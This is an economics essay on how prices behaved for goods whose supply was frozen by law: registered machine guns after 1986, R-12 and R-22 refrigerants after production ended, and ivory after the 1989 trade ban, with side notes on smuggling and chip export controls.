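Iannamico says prices doubled overnight when the ban arrived and then rose modestly for some years, but his own figures suggest a faster rise. If the price of an M16 went from $500 to $1,000 in 1986, it had to rise nearly 9% a year after inflation to reach $2,100 in 1992. It then rose about 8% a year from 1992 to 2017, and the Thompson and MP5 gained about 7% a year in the price guide.

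Hotelling's rule roughly predicts a jump followed by a long climb in the price of a scarce stock, but this climb was steeper than the interest rate on safe bonds. The risk of repeal, like the threat of government gold sales, might explain some of the excess. Repeal could cut the price of an M16 by 95%, to around its old price of $1,200 in 2017 dollars. If holders wanted a return of 3% a year after inflation, an 8% annual rise would compensate them for a repeal risk of about 5% a year, or roughly a 70% chance of repeal within 25 years. It is hard to believe that many buyers thought repeal was that likely.

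Unforeseen growth in demand is a better explanation for most of the excess. Iannamico thinks the internet was the main cause of this growth, because many Americans had previously believed that civilians couldn't own machine guns. The internet may explain the growth in later years, but it doesn't explain the growth between 1986 and 1992. Davies reports that some dealers also hold back a few guns until they think the price has risen enough.

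Prices seem to have risen more slowly since 2017, at least for the cheaper guns. LSB Auctions' *Transferable Military Armament Corp Ingram M10 MAC-10 .45 ACP Machine Gun* records a sale at $10,025, apparently in 2026, judging by the lot number. Consumer prices rose about 31% between 2017 and April 2025, so a MAC-10 would have had to sell for nearly $10,500 by then to match the 2017 price of $8,000 after inflation.

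### How far to trust these prices

All these growth rates depend on a handful of sales of guns that differ in maker and condition. A used M16 sold for $21,675 on GunBroker (2026) in May 2026. The factory Colt in the table had sold for 71% more thirteen months earlier, and the market is unlikely to have fallen that far in that time. Both guns also come from lists of the site's most expensive sales.

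Price guides have other problems. *UZI*, a guide by the dealer We Buy Guns, values an Uzi submachine gun at $15,000 to $19,000. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly seven or eight times its pre-ban price of $700. But the firm buys such guns, so it has a stake in what owners think they are worth. An October 2016 auction estimate put an unfired MAC-10, kept in a safe since 1980, at $2,500 to $4,000 (James D. Julia, 2016). A year later, the Machine Gun Price Guide listed the model at more than $8,000. Auctioneers often set estimates low to attract bidders, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain.

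Sellers exaggerated price growth before the ban too. The dealer Curtis Earl printed a graph in his catalogues showing that prices had risen 2,080% from 1965 to 1979, or 149% a year on average. That average is the total divided by 14 years, and the compound rate was about 25% a year.

### Paying for the registration

Automatic fire added little to a gun's price while the registry was open. Iannamico recalls that a Colt AR-15 cost $400 around 1982, only $100 less than an M16. The Truth About Guns, a gun blog, estimates that the closed registry now makes a price difference of roughly $20,000.

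Factories still make machine guns for the government, and licensed dealers may hold some as samples. Folloder reports that ATF's 2016 figures included 297,667 guns from after the cutoff and 17,020 older dealer samples, none of which private buyers can own. A new M16 for a police department should sell for close to its production cost, far below the price of an exempt one, but these prices are rarely public. Non-transferable guns can still be expensive. GunBroker's top sales for April 2026, all above $28,000, included an MP7, which was designed long after 1986 and presumably went to a licensed dealer.

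Broken and incomplete guns are better evidence. *NFA Machine Guns and the Collector's Market* (Sullivan, 2018), written for the Rock Island Auction Company, describes a British Sten submachine gun that sold for $8,050 even though a bullet hole had wrecked part of its mechanism. The gun had cost about $130 to make, in today's money. The same auction house sold a registered metal tube, with no gun attached, for $3,163 in 2011.

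The most extreme example is the auto sear, a small part that the law counts as a machine gun. Sellers once advertised auto sears for as little as $29, and a registered one sold for $37,375 in April 2018. Some manufacturers had registered parts like these before the deadline, which let them stockpile registrations without paying to build guns. A man who bought an auto sear in 1979 but never registered it sued for the right to sell it, and a federal appeals court threw out his case (Bloomberg Law, *Gun Owner Loses Suit for Right to Sell Firearm Conversion Device*, 2023). His part was old enough to have qualified, but no private buyer can lawfully buy it because it is unregistered.

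### Why so little supply leaked in

Old magazines could still be imported after the 1994 ban. But an unregistered machine gun is contraband regardless of its age, so private buyers in the United States cannot legally buy pre-1986 guns from foreign stockpiles.

The registry also tracks each gun after the first sale by listing its past transactions. The buyer submits fingerprints and pays the $200 tax, and ATF checks the buyer's background before approving the transfer. Approval could take six months in 2018. Anyone caught with a gun that is unregistered, or registered to someone else, risks ten years in prison, a $250,000 fine and the loss of the gun, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

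ATF seized 1,280 illegal machine guns in 2006. Illegal guns have little effect on the price of registered ones because the two have different buyers. Someone who pays $20,000 for a registered M16 wants to own it without fear of prison, which he can't do with an illegal gun. A registry can therefore preserve the premium on registered goods without stopping illegal production, but a chip registry would do so only if chip buyers cared as much about staying legal.

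### What could end the premium

Sullivan argues that machine gun owners are safe from sudden losses because changes in the law are unlikely or visible well in advance. But advance warning wouldn't protect owners, because prices would fall as soon as the news came out.

The most serious recent threat came in August 2024, when a federal judge in Kansas ruled that the 1986 provision was unconstitutional as applied to a defendant named Tamori Morgan, according to America's 1st Freedom's *Court Rules Against Federal Machinegun Law*. An M16 still sold for $37,026 the following April, so the ruling did not deter every buyer. The Tenth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2025, holding that the Second Amendment does not protect machine guns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Rejects Man's Challenge to Machine Gun Charge* (2025).

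Other appeals courts have agreed. The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Machine Gun Ban is Constitutional, Sixth Circuit Says*, 2025), and the Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected another challenge in January 2026. The Fifth Circuit case went to the Supreme Court in July 2026, but the justices have less reason to take it up because the appeals courts agree.

Congress could also repeal the ban. America First Policy Institute's *The National Firearms Act* calls for dismantling the 1934 act, and a 2025 law removed the transfer tax on most of the items that act covers. But the 1986 ban is in a different statute, so repealing the 1934 act alone would not let factories sell new machine guns to civilians. A second amnesty would add to the lawful stock without a repeal. A 2026 ATF proposal would only simplify transfers between licensed businesses, so it would not increase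 the stock.

Lawful substitutes could lower the premium more gradually. According to Davies, an ordinary AR-15 fires about 45 rounds a minute, while a typical machine gun fires 600 to 800. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, are not machine guns. A buyer who mainly wants rapid fire might accept a bump stock instead, but a collector who wants a wartime Thompson won't, so the MAC-10 would probably lose customers first.

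## R-12 refrigerant after CFC production ended

R-12 is a refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of an air conditioner. US factories stopped making it at the end of 1995, but owners of older cars could still buy and use what was left. The lawful stock was certain to shrink because R-12 leaks and has to be replaced, unlike guns and magazines, which last for decades. The wholesale price rose from about $1 a pound in the 1980s to $20 in 1996. Taxes caused most of the increase before the ban, and the 1996 peak was brief.

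### Why car air conditioners needed refills

R-12, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that DuPont sold as Freon, was used in car air conditioners. A household refrigerator holds its refrigerant in a sealed metal circuit that seldom leaks, but a car air conditioner has flexible hoses between its parts, and the gas seeps out through the hoses and seals. In *The High Cost of Cool*, a paper for a think tank critical of the phase-out, Lieberman (1994) counted about 140 million American cars and trucks with CFC air conditioners. Garages serviced some 20 million of them a year, and a refill took up to three pounds.

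Leaked CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, at first required countries to halve CFC production, but developed countries later agreed to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995. US law let people keep using existing R-12 indefinitely but banned sales of small cans to the public. Car owners who had topped up their own air conditioners for a few dollars now had to pay a certified mechanic.

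Sweden allowed existing stocks to be used for a much shorter time. According to Shapiro & Associates' *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (1998), a study for the Canadian government, Sweden banned refilling with CFCs from January 1998 and their use in existing equipment, apart from household appliances, from January 2000. Holders could export CFCs only for destruction. A Swedish dealer had little reason to hoard R-12, because nobody could lawfully put it into a car after 1997.

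Unlike gun makers in 1994, CFC manufacturers did not rush to produce before the US deadline. Quotas limited output in 1994 and 1995 to a quarter of the 1986 level. Output, weighted by the damage each CFC does to ozone, fell from about 320,000 tons in 1989 to 78,000 in 1994, right at the limit, and then to 35,000 in 1995, according to federal figures reproduced by Seattle Central College. So producers used less than half of their quota in the last year they had one. *Final production year left a dribble of CFCs* (1996), in the refrigeration trade paper ACHR News, forecast that car air conditioning would absorb most of the 1995 output.

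This restraint is odd, because the trade expected prices to rise. A survey in ACHR News' *Refrigerants* (April 1995) found that cars would need R-12 for another ten years and that existing stocks would become more expensive. Smuggling probably explains part of the restraint.

### How much of the price was tax

Congress began taxing CFCs in 1990 to speed the change to other refrigerants. The tax started at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. It was $5.35 by 1995 and then rose by 45 cents a year.

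The table combines wholesale prices from Lieberman for 1994, from The Christian Science Monitor's *Cost of Coolness Makes Hot Topic* for the 1980s and 1995, and from Shapiro & Associates for 1996. The last column subtracts the tax to show what was left for the producer and the dealers.

| Date | Wholesale price per pound | Federal tax | Price less tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | $1 | None | $1 |
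| June 1994 | $8–10 | $4.35 | $3.65–5.65 |
| Summer 1995 | $8–10 | $5.35 | $2.65–4.65 |
| 1996, before the spike | $9.50 | $5.80 | $3.70 |
| 1996, peak | $20 | $5.80 | $14.20 |

The price of R-12 rose by $7 to $9 between the 1980s and 1995, and the tax accounts for three-fifths to three-quarters of that increase. Excluding the tax, sellers still received roughly two to three times as much in 1995 as in the 1980s, after adjusting for inflation.

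Between June 1994 and the summer of 1995, the price of R-12 stayed at $8 to $10 while the tax rose by a dollar, so sellers received less after tax even though production was only months from ending. Anyone who bought R-12 in 1994 to profit from the ban had made no profit after a year. The price less tax rose sharply only in 1996, when it nearly quadrupled for a short time.

Motorists paid much more than the wholesale price. A Manhattan repairer told The Christian Science Monitor that his cost for a 30-pound tank had risen from $100 to $400, and that he charged at least $300 for a job that used to cost $100. Some of the higher charge covered training and a $5,000 recycling machine. In the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*, the owner of a California car air-conditioning business complained that customers could not afford the gas and that business was "way off".

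### The tax on inventories

Because the tax on R-12 rose every January, dealers could have profited by stocking up in December at the old rate and selling in January at a price that reflected the new one. Congress prevented this with a floor-stocks tax, which is a tax on goods already in inventory. On January 1, anyone holding more than a small amount of new R-12 for sale owed the difference between the new rate and the tax already paid on it. In January 1995 the difference was $1 a pound. Without the floor-stocks tax, a dealer who bought at $8 a pound in December and sold at $9 in January would have made 12.5% in a few weeks. The tax would have taken that entire gain.

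The tax rate kept rising after production ended, so from 1996 each pound of R-12 in a dealer's warehouse cost him another 45 cents every January, on top of interest and storage. Under Hotelling's rule, the tax works like a storage charge. A dealer who held R-12 worth $9.50 a pound and could earn 10% elsewhere needed to expect a price of $10.90 a year later, a rise of nearly 15%, to cover the tax and the forgone return. Dealers who expected less had a reason to sell at once, which put more R-12 on the market early and left less for later.

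The tax applied only to stock held for sale or for further manufacture, so a company that stored R-12 for its own chillers did not pay it. Recycled refrigerant was also exempt. A reclaimer selling at $9.50 could keep the whole price, an advantage of nearly $6 a pound over a seller of newly made R-12.

### How long the stock would last

Once production stopped, R-12 could lawfully come from three sources. The first was the stockpile of new gas made before 1996. The second was recovery, in which a mechanic pumps the gas out of a system before repairing or scrapping it, in order to clean and reuse the gas. The third was reclamation, in which a specialist firm purifies used gas to the standard of new gas for resale. One firm, Coolgas, also wanted to make R-12 by chemically converting another refrigerant, CFC-11. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, refused, saying that the Clean Air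 Act did not permit it.

Recovery of R-12 depends heavily on its price. At $1 a pound, the three pounds in a car were worth $3, and collecting them took up to half an hour and required a machine costing about $1,000. At $10 a pound, they were worth $30. Lieberman doubted in 1994 that recovery would make up the shortfall, since many mechanics who serviced small systems were ignoring the rule that required it. But higher prices gave them more reason to comply.

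The best estimate of US inventories comes from a 1997 report for the EPA, which Shapiro & Associates summarize. It put them at about 50 million pounds on January 1, 1997, within a range of 31 to 69 million. Car and equipment makers held 30%, packagers and reclaimers 25%, and parts chains and their distributors 20%. Distributors who supplied buildings and shops held most of the rest. Only 21 to 33 million pounds counted as stockpiles, and the remainder was ordinary stock on its way to customers. Car and equipment makers held about half of the stockpiles, presumably to service equipment they had already sold, so speculators can't have held much.

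Mahoney (1999), in *How much CFC-12 is actually left?*, puts 1998 demand at 27 million pounds, 83% of it for vehicles. Stocks at the start of 1997 were therefore equal to a little under two years of use, compared with more than 16 years for assault weapons in 1994. Shapiro & Associates expected US supplies to last one or two years at best and thought they might run short during 1998. Some manufacturers disagreed and thought the estimates of their own inventories were too low.

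The ratio makes R-12 look scarcer than it was because it leaves out the gas inside working equipment, much of which mechanics could recover. Demand was also shrinking. New cars had switched to R-134a by 1995, and each scrapped R-12 car left one fewer to refill and could supply some gas. *ACHR News' Are There Enough Refrigerant Supplies to Go Around?* quotes an industry assessment of R-12 as "Tight, not oversupplied", with most of the cars that used it likely to be gone by 2002.

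The same assessment found a surplus of R-502, a supermarket refrigerant that also contained a CFC. Supermarkets refit their stores often, and the new equipment did not use R-502, so demand fell faster than supply, which kept the price down. Car owners had no comparable occasion to switch and mostly kept their old system until they replaced the car.

### The cost of converting a car

An owner who didn't want to pay for R-12 could have a mechanic convert the air conditioner to R-134a. This meant flushing out the old gas and oil and replacing the hoses, seals and some other parts. Lieberman puts the average cost of a conversion at $433 in 1994. An ordinary refill cost about $100, up from $20 to $40 in 1991.

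These figures give a rough choke price for R-12. Suppose a car needs two more refills before its owner scraps it, the average Lieberman assumes. Each refill takes three pounds of refrigerant and $40 of labour. An owner who converts pays $433 now, including the first fill of R-134a, and about $82 for a later refill, assuming that garages charge $14 a pound for R-134a, twice its wholesale price. That totals about $515. Two refills of R-12 at a retail price of p dollars a pound cost 2 × (40 + 3p) dollars, so converting is cheaper when R-12 retails for more than about $72 a pound.

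| Cost of conversion | R-12 price at which it pays, two refills left | R-12 price at which it pays, one refill left |
|---|---|---|
| $433 | $72 | $131 |
| $200 (assumed) | $34 | $53 |

Retail prices in 1994 were about twice wholesale, so garages probably charged about $40 when the wholesale price peaked at $20 in 1996. Even then, a conversion at the average cost would not have paid for itself. A simpler $200 conversion would have, if the car was going to need at least two more refills. On these numbers, Lieberman was right to expect that few owners would convert unless R-12 became prohibitively expensive or unavailable.

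For most of the fleet, the most an owner would pay for R-12 was probably lower than the cost of conversion suggests, because owners could also go without air conditioning. Lieberman estimates that a broken air conditioner took several hundred dollars off a car's resale value. That loss matters for a five-year-old car but hardly at all for one about to be scrapped, so as the fleet aged, a growing share of owners had little reason to pay for either R-12 or a conversion.

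### Smuggled R-12

Developing countries could keep making CFCs for at least another ten years, and Russia also kept producing them. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a briefing by a campaign group that has investigated the trade undercover, cites an official estimate that smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of R-12 into the United States in 1994–95. Mahoney gives the figure as 15 to 30 million pounds. The two match exactly if the tonnes are short tons of 2,000 pounds, so the estimate in metric tonnes is probably about 10% lower.

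Smugglers mostly relied on false export papers. Cargo bound for another country could pass through a US port untaxed, so smugglers declared that theirs was going to Latin America or the Caribbean, then sold it in the United States. In the first such case to reach a jury, in March 1995, a Miami court heard that two men had landed a container at Newark and paid a customs broker a $24,750 bribe to make it look as though it had gone on to Venezuela. Other dealers labelled new gas as recycled gas, which faced looser controls. Some in South Africa pumped new gas into mining equipment and took it out again so that they could sell it to Americans as used.

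The tax made smuggling profitable even before R-12 was scarce. Four containers that Malaysian customs officers seized in 2000 held 4,600 cylinders, or about 34,500 pounds per container at 30 pounds per cylinder. For a load that size, the Newark bribe comes to 72 cents a pound, and the tax at the 1995 rate would have been $5.35 a pound, or about $185,000. Nvidia chips have no comparable tax to evade, so smugglers have to make their profit from scarcity alone.

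The Christian Science Monitor reported in the summer of 1995 that refrigerant was the second most valuable illegal import in the port of Miami, after cocaine. The government had formed a task force in October 1994, with staff from Customs, the EPA and the tax service. The Environmental Investigation Agency dates the task force to 1995, but the newspaper was writing at the time. Between 1998 and mid-2003, US courts convicted 119 defendants of smuggling CFCs and similar chemicals. They imposed a total of $40 million in fines and 76 years in prison, and the authorities seized 900 tonnes of CFCs.

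That haul is about 2 million pounds over more than five years, far less than the 15 to 30 million pounds that arrived in 1994–95 alone. Prosecutions of large dealers probably did more. *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You*, a flyer warning the trade about illegal stock, describes a Florida distributor that brought in more than 8 million pounds. Its president went to prison for 37 months, and the court fined the company over $37 million. If those imports fell within 1994–95, the firm handled between a quarter and half of the estimated total.

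The flyer also warns that Customs could confiscate smuggled gas from anyone in the chain of sale, including someone who had bought it from a reputable wholesaler. But R-12 has no serial number, so once a dealer had transferred smuggled gas into his own cylinders, a mechanic had little chance of telling it from lawful gas. Unlike unregistered machine guns, smuggled R-12 therefore competed directly with the lawful stock.

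### How far smuggling held the price down

Smuggling seems to have had a large effect on the market before the deadline. DuPont complained in 1995 that contraband was selling below any lawful producer's costs and had driven prices down sharply. It decided not to make its full allowance for the year. DuPont also sold the replacement refrigerants, so it had an interest in stricter enforcement, but the flat price and the unused quotas support its account.

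Smuggling may have added much less to the stock that remained after the ban than the amount smuggled, because each smuggled pound replaced one that a lawful producer could have made and sold. The unused part of the 1995 quota was equivalent to about 95 million pounds, several times the yearly volume of smuggled R-12. But that quota covered all CFCs, including those for foam and solvents, and nobody knows how much of it producers would have used for R-12.

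From 1996, lawful producers could no longer adjust their output in response to smuggling, so smuggled gas added to the total supply. Mahoney reports that law enforcement had halved the volume of smuggling in 1996–97, which implies 3.75 to 7.5 million pounds a year, or 14% to 28% of 1998 demand. If Americans used 27 million pounds a year, a stock of 50 million pounds would last about 22 months without smuggling and 26 to 31 months with it. At an interest rate of 10%, making the stock last four to nine months longer lowers today's price by only 3% to 7%.

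This calculation assumes that dealers knew how much was coming in, but they did not. The 1997 estimate for the EPA acknowledged illegal imports but did not count them, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the shortage. Mahoney notes that the high estimate of supply for early 1998 was more than double the low one. With that much uncertainty, a rumour of a shortage could plausibly double the price, and a few large shipments could bring it down again. Smuggling probably helped to end the 1996 price spike, but recovered gas and the shrinking fleet would have had much of the same effect more slowly.

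### Prices after the 1996 peak

Dated prices for R-12 after 1996 are scarce. Hudson Technologies' *Form 10-KSB* (2001), the annual report of a New York company that sells and reclaims refrigerants, provides indirect evidence. Hudson's revenue fell 14% in 2000, mainly because it sold less refrigerant to the car repair trade, and it expected lower prices and volumes across the industry. It lost $4.0 million in 1999 and $2.4 million in 2000. These results cover all its refrigerants and reflect a deliberate move into services, so they are better evidence of demand for R-12 than of its price.

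Later quotes are undated and come from enthusiasts and traders. In *R-12 AC Refrigerant*, Shirey asked other Corvette restorers whether $75 a can was reasonable, and one replied that the going rate had been about $30 a pound the year before. In *R12 Refrigerant*, Larry M. discusses a distributor's quote of $1,025 for 30 pounds, or about $34 a pound. RefrigerantHQ's *R-12 Freon Refrigerant Fact Info Sheet* lists a cylinder at $600 to $1,000, or $20 to $33 a pound, and describes the price as stable.

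So R-12 did not become cheap again. The remaining buyers include people restoring old cars who want the original refrigerant, much as a gun collector might insist on a wartime Thompson, and they need only a few pounds. But a dealer who bought at the 1996 peak and sold many years later at $20 to $34 would have done poorly after interest, inflation and the tax on his inventory.

### R-22 as a second test

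R-22 was the standard refrigerant in American home air conditioners. It harms ozone less than R-12 does, so the treaty allowed a later phaseout, and US production for this use ended in 2020. Congress never applied the CFC tax to R-22, so its price is a cleaner measure of scarcity than R-12's.

The price of R-22 rose long before the deadline. Powell (2007), in *R-22 Users Hit Hard in the Wallet*, reports that a 30-pound canister cost about $75 in April 2007, or $2.50 a pound, and that people in the trade expected it to reach $125, or about $4.17 a pound. One Florida contractor had bought several pallets ahead of the increase. Manufacturers blamed the shrinking quotas, strong demand and costly raw materials. The Environmental Investigation Agency's valuations of the gas in two smuggling cases from 2010 work out to $3.80 to $4.30 a pound, which suggests that the forecast was about right.

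Rising prices also increased supply. Hudson Technologies told investors in 2012 that a higher R-22 price gave contractors a reason to recover used gas and return it for reclamation. Its first-quarter profit that year was $2.5 million, up from $1.1 million a year earlier.

The government then published a firm timetable. New R-22 supply would be about 22 million pounds in 2015 and fall by roughly 4.5 million a year to zero in 2020, according to Hudson Technologies' *Form 10-K* for 2018. In October 2017, with two years of production left, Hudson bought a large competitor, Airgas-Refrigerants, for about $209 million, borrowing $185 million to do it. The competitor's stock of R-22 was important enough that the contract adjusted the purchase price according to its size.

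Prices fell the next year. Hudson reported a "significant selling price correction" and wrote down its inventory by $35.9 million, more than a fifth of its 2018 revenue. The filing doesn't break down the loss by refrigerant, but R-22 probably accounted for much of it. New supply was still shrinking on schedule, so prices must have fallen because stocks were larger or demand was weaker than dealers had expected. One contractor had predicted to Powell in 2007 that the stockpiles would outlast demand. Another pointed out that home systems typically last 15 years, which means that by 2018 owners had replaced much of the R-22 equipment from the early 2000s.

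The price of R-22 fell before its ban took effect, even though the date was known in advance. Holders had misjudged how much R-22 others held and how quickly customers would stop buying it.

### R-410A and the 2025 cut-off

R-410A, the blend of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced R-22 in home systems, doesn't harm ozone but is a strong greenhouse gas. Governments are now reducing the supply of HFCs too. European dealers built up huge stocks of them in 2014, before EU quotas began, but this delayed the shortage by a few years at most. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that prices peaked in 2018, when the EU cut supply by 37%, at six to 13 times their 2015 level.

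US quotas on HFCs began in 2022. *Hudson Technologies' Earnings Calls* record a 48% rise in revenue for the third quarter of that year, which the company attributed to higher prices for certain refrigerants. Hudson's net income later fell from about $52 million in 2023 to $24 million in 2024 and $17 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Hudson Technologies Inc /NY*. These totals don't separate R-410A from other products, but this rise and fall resembles what happened with R-22.

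From January 1, 2025, manufacturers and importers could no longer supply new home systems that use R-410A, but the gas itself stayed on sale. Installers initially had until January 1, 2026 to fit systems made before the cut-off, so a distributor who had stocked up in 2024 had a year to sell them. In autumn 2025 the EPA proposed to drop the installation deadline, which would let distributors sell their remaining stock indefinitely instead of discounting it to clear it in time. It is unclear how many units they still held in 2026 and at what price they sold them. Buyers of these systems also have to consider the next 15 years of repairs, since any refill will need R-410A, and the government is cutting its supply.

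## Ivory acquired before trade bans

In October 1989, members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) voted to ban international trade in African elephant ivory. People who already owned ivory could still sell it domestically if national law allowed. In China, the price of raw tusks, adjusted for inflation, fell by nearly two-thirds between 1989 and 2002. By 2014 it had risen to eleven times the 2002 level, but by early 2017 it had fallen by nearly two-thirds.

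The ivory ban drove some buyers away directly, whereas R-12 lost its buyers gradually as old cars were scrapped. Poachers also kept supplying new tusks that looked like the old ones, so the price of old ivory always depended partly on the supply of poached ivory.

### What the 1989 ban left legal

Stiles (2004), in *The ivory trade and elephant conservation*, puts the number of African elephants at 1.34 million in the late 1970s and 608,000 in 1989. CITES responded by moving the species to Appendix I, its list of species banned from international commercial trade. The ban took effect in January 1990. National governments still controlled domestic sales, which remained legal in the two largest markets, China and the United States, for more than 25 years.

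CITES later made two exceptions. In 1999 it let Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sell 50 tonnes of government ivory to Japan. In 2008 it let the same three countries and South Africa sell 107 tonnes to China and Japan. This ivory came from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed to control the population.

A tusk has no maker's serial number, and one from 1985 looks much like one from 1995, so the law had to rely on permits and licences. In 2014, for example, an owner in Canada offered Chinese buyers three pairs of tusks with CITES export and import permits ('t Sas-Rolfes 2014). Inside China, the government licensed the businesses that could handle ivory, including 17 processing companies and 87 shops by 2004, and 34 factories and 130 shops by 2015.

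### How much ivory there was

Nobody counted the world's privately owned ivory when the ban began. Hong Kong dealers still had more than 100 tonnes in 2014, 24 years later. China bought 62 tonnes in the 2008 sale and released about 5 tonnes a year to its factories, so that purchase alone could supply them for about 12 years.

China's whole purchase of 62 tonnes was small compared with the illegal trade. Officials around the world were seizing 30 to 40 tonnes of raw ivory a year. If they caught a fifth of what was smuggled, as 't Sas-Rolfes supposes for illustration, smugglers were shipping 150 to 200 tonnes a year, and China's purchase equalled four or five months of that trade.

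The largest reserve of ivory was on living elephants. At 10 kilograms per animal, Africa's elephants carried about 6,000 tonnes in 1989, some 60 times what Hong Kong's dealers held in 2014. Lawful buyers of machine guns had no comparable source of new supply after 1986.

Governments also accumulated ivory by seizing it. *Global Ivory Market Prices since the 1989 CITES Ban* (Sosnowski, Knowles and colleagues, 2019) estimates that governments destroyed about 40% of the ivory seized between 1991 and 2016.

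### Prices just after the ban

The table gives prices per kilogram of raw ivory in 2017 dollars, from a list that Sosnowski and colleagues compiled from earlier surveys and news reports. Most are for tusks of 5 to 10 kilograms, but the tusks priced in the United States and some of those priced in Vietnam and China were smaller. The 2015 figure for Vietnam is the median of 17 prices.

| Market | 1988 or 1989 | 1999–2003 | Later |
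|---|---|---|---|
| China | $495 | $181 | $1,992 (2014), $730 (2017) |
| Japan | $521 | $287 | – |
| Hong Kong | $342 | $312 | – |
| Vietnam | $272 | $427 | $1,795 (2010), $1,052 (2015) |
| United States | $181 | $206 | $221 (2007) |
| Cameroon | $132 | $52 | – |
| Gabon | $100 | $49 | – |
| Nigeria | $39 | $65 | – |

Prices fell in China, Japan and most of the African markets, but hardly changed in Hong Kong. The quickest recorded fall was in Sri Lanka, where the price of raw ivory dropped from $464 in 1989 to $124 in 1990. In the United States, the price rose 25% in the first year and then stayed between $206 and $253 until 2007.

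In a larger dataset, the fall in Chinese prices comes later than one would expect. Do and colleagues collected 4,873 prices of raw ivory from 72 countries and took the median for each country and year. Their Chinese prices rise about 5% a year after inflation from 1970 to 1992, fall by about 73% between 1992 and 1993, and then rise 5.5% a year until 2014. Do and colleagues attribute the fall to enforcement of the 1989 ban. But every dealer knew about the ban by the end of 1989, so the price should have dropped then, unless dealers doubted that governments would enforce it. The date may also be unreliable, because prices fluctuated so much in 1992 and 1993 that they left both years out of one of their statistical tests.

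### Why the ban lowered prices

A ban raises the price of a good if it cuts supply more than demand, and lowers it if it cuts demand more. To test which had happened with ivory, Stiles reasoned that if demand had stayed the same, prices should have risen in countries with few or no elephants, which depended on imports, and fallen in countries with many elephants, whose dealers could no longer export. The price falls in Cameroon and Gabon are therefore weak evidence that demand fell. The falls in China and Japan are stronger evidence, because both countries relied on imported tusks.

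Prices in those two countries seem to have fallen because demand fell, not because smugglers flooded the market. More smuggled ivory would have given carvers more work, but Stiles's figures show that the number of ivory carvers dropped between the late 1980s and 2002, from at least 600 to none in Hong Kong, from about 900 to between 100 and 200 in China, and from about 200 to 107 in Japan. Some carvers may have moved into hidden workshops.

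People in the trade told Stiles's survey team that both supply and demand had shrunk, especially demand in the West. Campaigns in North America, Europe and Japan had made ivory shameful to buy, and under new import laws tourists could be prosecuted for bringing carvings home. In China, local demand was growing as people became richer. The Chinese price probably fell because carvers there lost foreign customers faster than they gained local ones.

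According to 't Sas-Rolfes, the economist Carolyn Fischer calls this a stigma effect, in which law-abiding buyers leave the market once a product is illegal or mixed up with illegal supplies, while other buyers stay. 't Sas-Rolfes adds that some Asian buyers may want ivory more after a ban, because owning it shows that they are beyond the reach of the law. A ban can therefore raise or lower demand, depending on who the buyers are. Registered machine guns remained legal in the United States, so the 1986 ban gave collectors no reason to stop buying them.

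### The rise to 2014

The best-known figure for ivory prices is a tenfold rise after the ban, between 1989 and 2014. It comes from *Increasing value of ivory poses major threat to elephant populations*, a University of Bristol press release about work by Sosnowski and colleagues. The release adds that prices have slowly declined since 2014. The researchers used 291 prices, 182 from market surveys and 109 from publications and news reports, and adjusted them for inflation by converting them to 2017 dollars.

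Much of the tenfold increase seems to reflect a change in the samples. The ten prices in dollars for 1989 in the published list are all for raw tusks, and five are from Africa. Only one of the twelve prices for 2014 is from Africa, and the list for that year includes American carvings at nearly $7,000 a kilogram. The simple average of the listed prices rose about ninefold between the two years, but the price of raw ivory in China rose only fourfold. Individual prices also vary widely. The list has two Chinese prices for raw ivory in 2013, $569 and $5,494.

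Their fitted curve falls slowly after 1989, then starts to rise sharply sometime after 2000. The rise was concentrated in Asia. In Japan, the price of larger tusks went from $181–311 in 2002 to $302–362 in 2009 (in 2013 dollars), and in the United States it hardly changed. A worldwide shortage would probably have raised prices more in Japan and the United States.

Growing demand in China explains this pattern better. 't Sas-Rolfes points to rising incomes, a general boom in luxury goods, and a government campaign to promote traditional crafts. In 2006, China put the ivory carving of Beijing and Guangzhou on its first national list of cultural heritage.

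### Legal ivory sold for less

Sosnowski and colleagues found that legal ivory was cheaper than illegal ivory in most regions, whereas a registered machine gun costs many times as much as an unregistered one. They modelled the logarithm of the price as a function of region, legality, type of ivory, the price of gold and an index of illegal trade. With the other factors held constant, they estimated that legal ivory was 73% cheaper than illegal ivory in East Asia and 83% cheaper in Europe. In Africa the difference was about 20% and not statistically significant. In South and South-East Asia, the two prices were almost equal.

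Legal ivory was also cheaper than illegal ivory in China. In 2011, small tusks cost $471 a kilogram from the government and $777 on the black market in Fuzhou. In 2014, factories paid roughly $480 to $660 for large legal tusks, while small illegal ones reportedly sold for $2,100 in Beijing. 't Sas-Rolfes finds the difference hard to explain.

Part of the answer is probably that the government price was not a market price. The state was the only seller of newly imported legal ivory and supplied it to licensed factories, so a private investor who wanted a tusk could not buy one at $471. The tusks from Canada allow a fairer comparison. A Guangzhou factory offered $660 a kilogram for them, and a private dealer offered $1,100. But at an open auction in France in July 2014, Chinese buyers paid only about $630 a kilogram for legal tusks, so restricted access can't be the whole explanation.

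Black-market ivory necklaces and bracelets in Beijing and Fuzhou were consistently cheaper than legal ones. Shoppers apparently paid extra for legal finished goods, although no such premium appears in raw tusk prices.

### Storing tusks as an investment

Ivory lasts for decades, costs little to store and earns nothing until it is sold, so Hotelling's rule should fit it well. 't Sas-Rolfes thinks speculators had more reason to hold tusks after interest rates fell sharply following the 2008 financial crisis.

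Kremer and Morcom's model also includes the living elephants, whose survival can depend solely on what traders expect. If traders expect elephants to die out, they expect ivory to become scarce, so they buy and store it now. Their buying raises the price, which encourages poaching and can cause the extinction they expected. If traders instead expect elephants to survive, they have less reason to store ivory, poaching stays lower and the same herd may survive.

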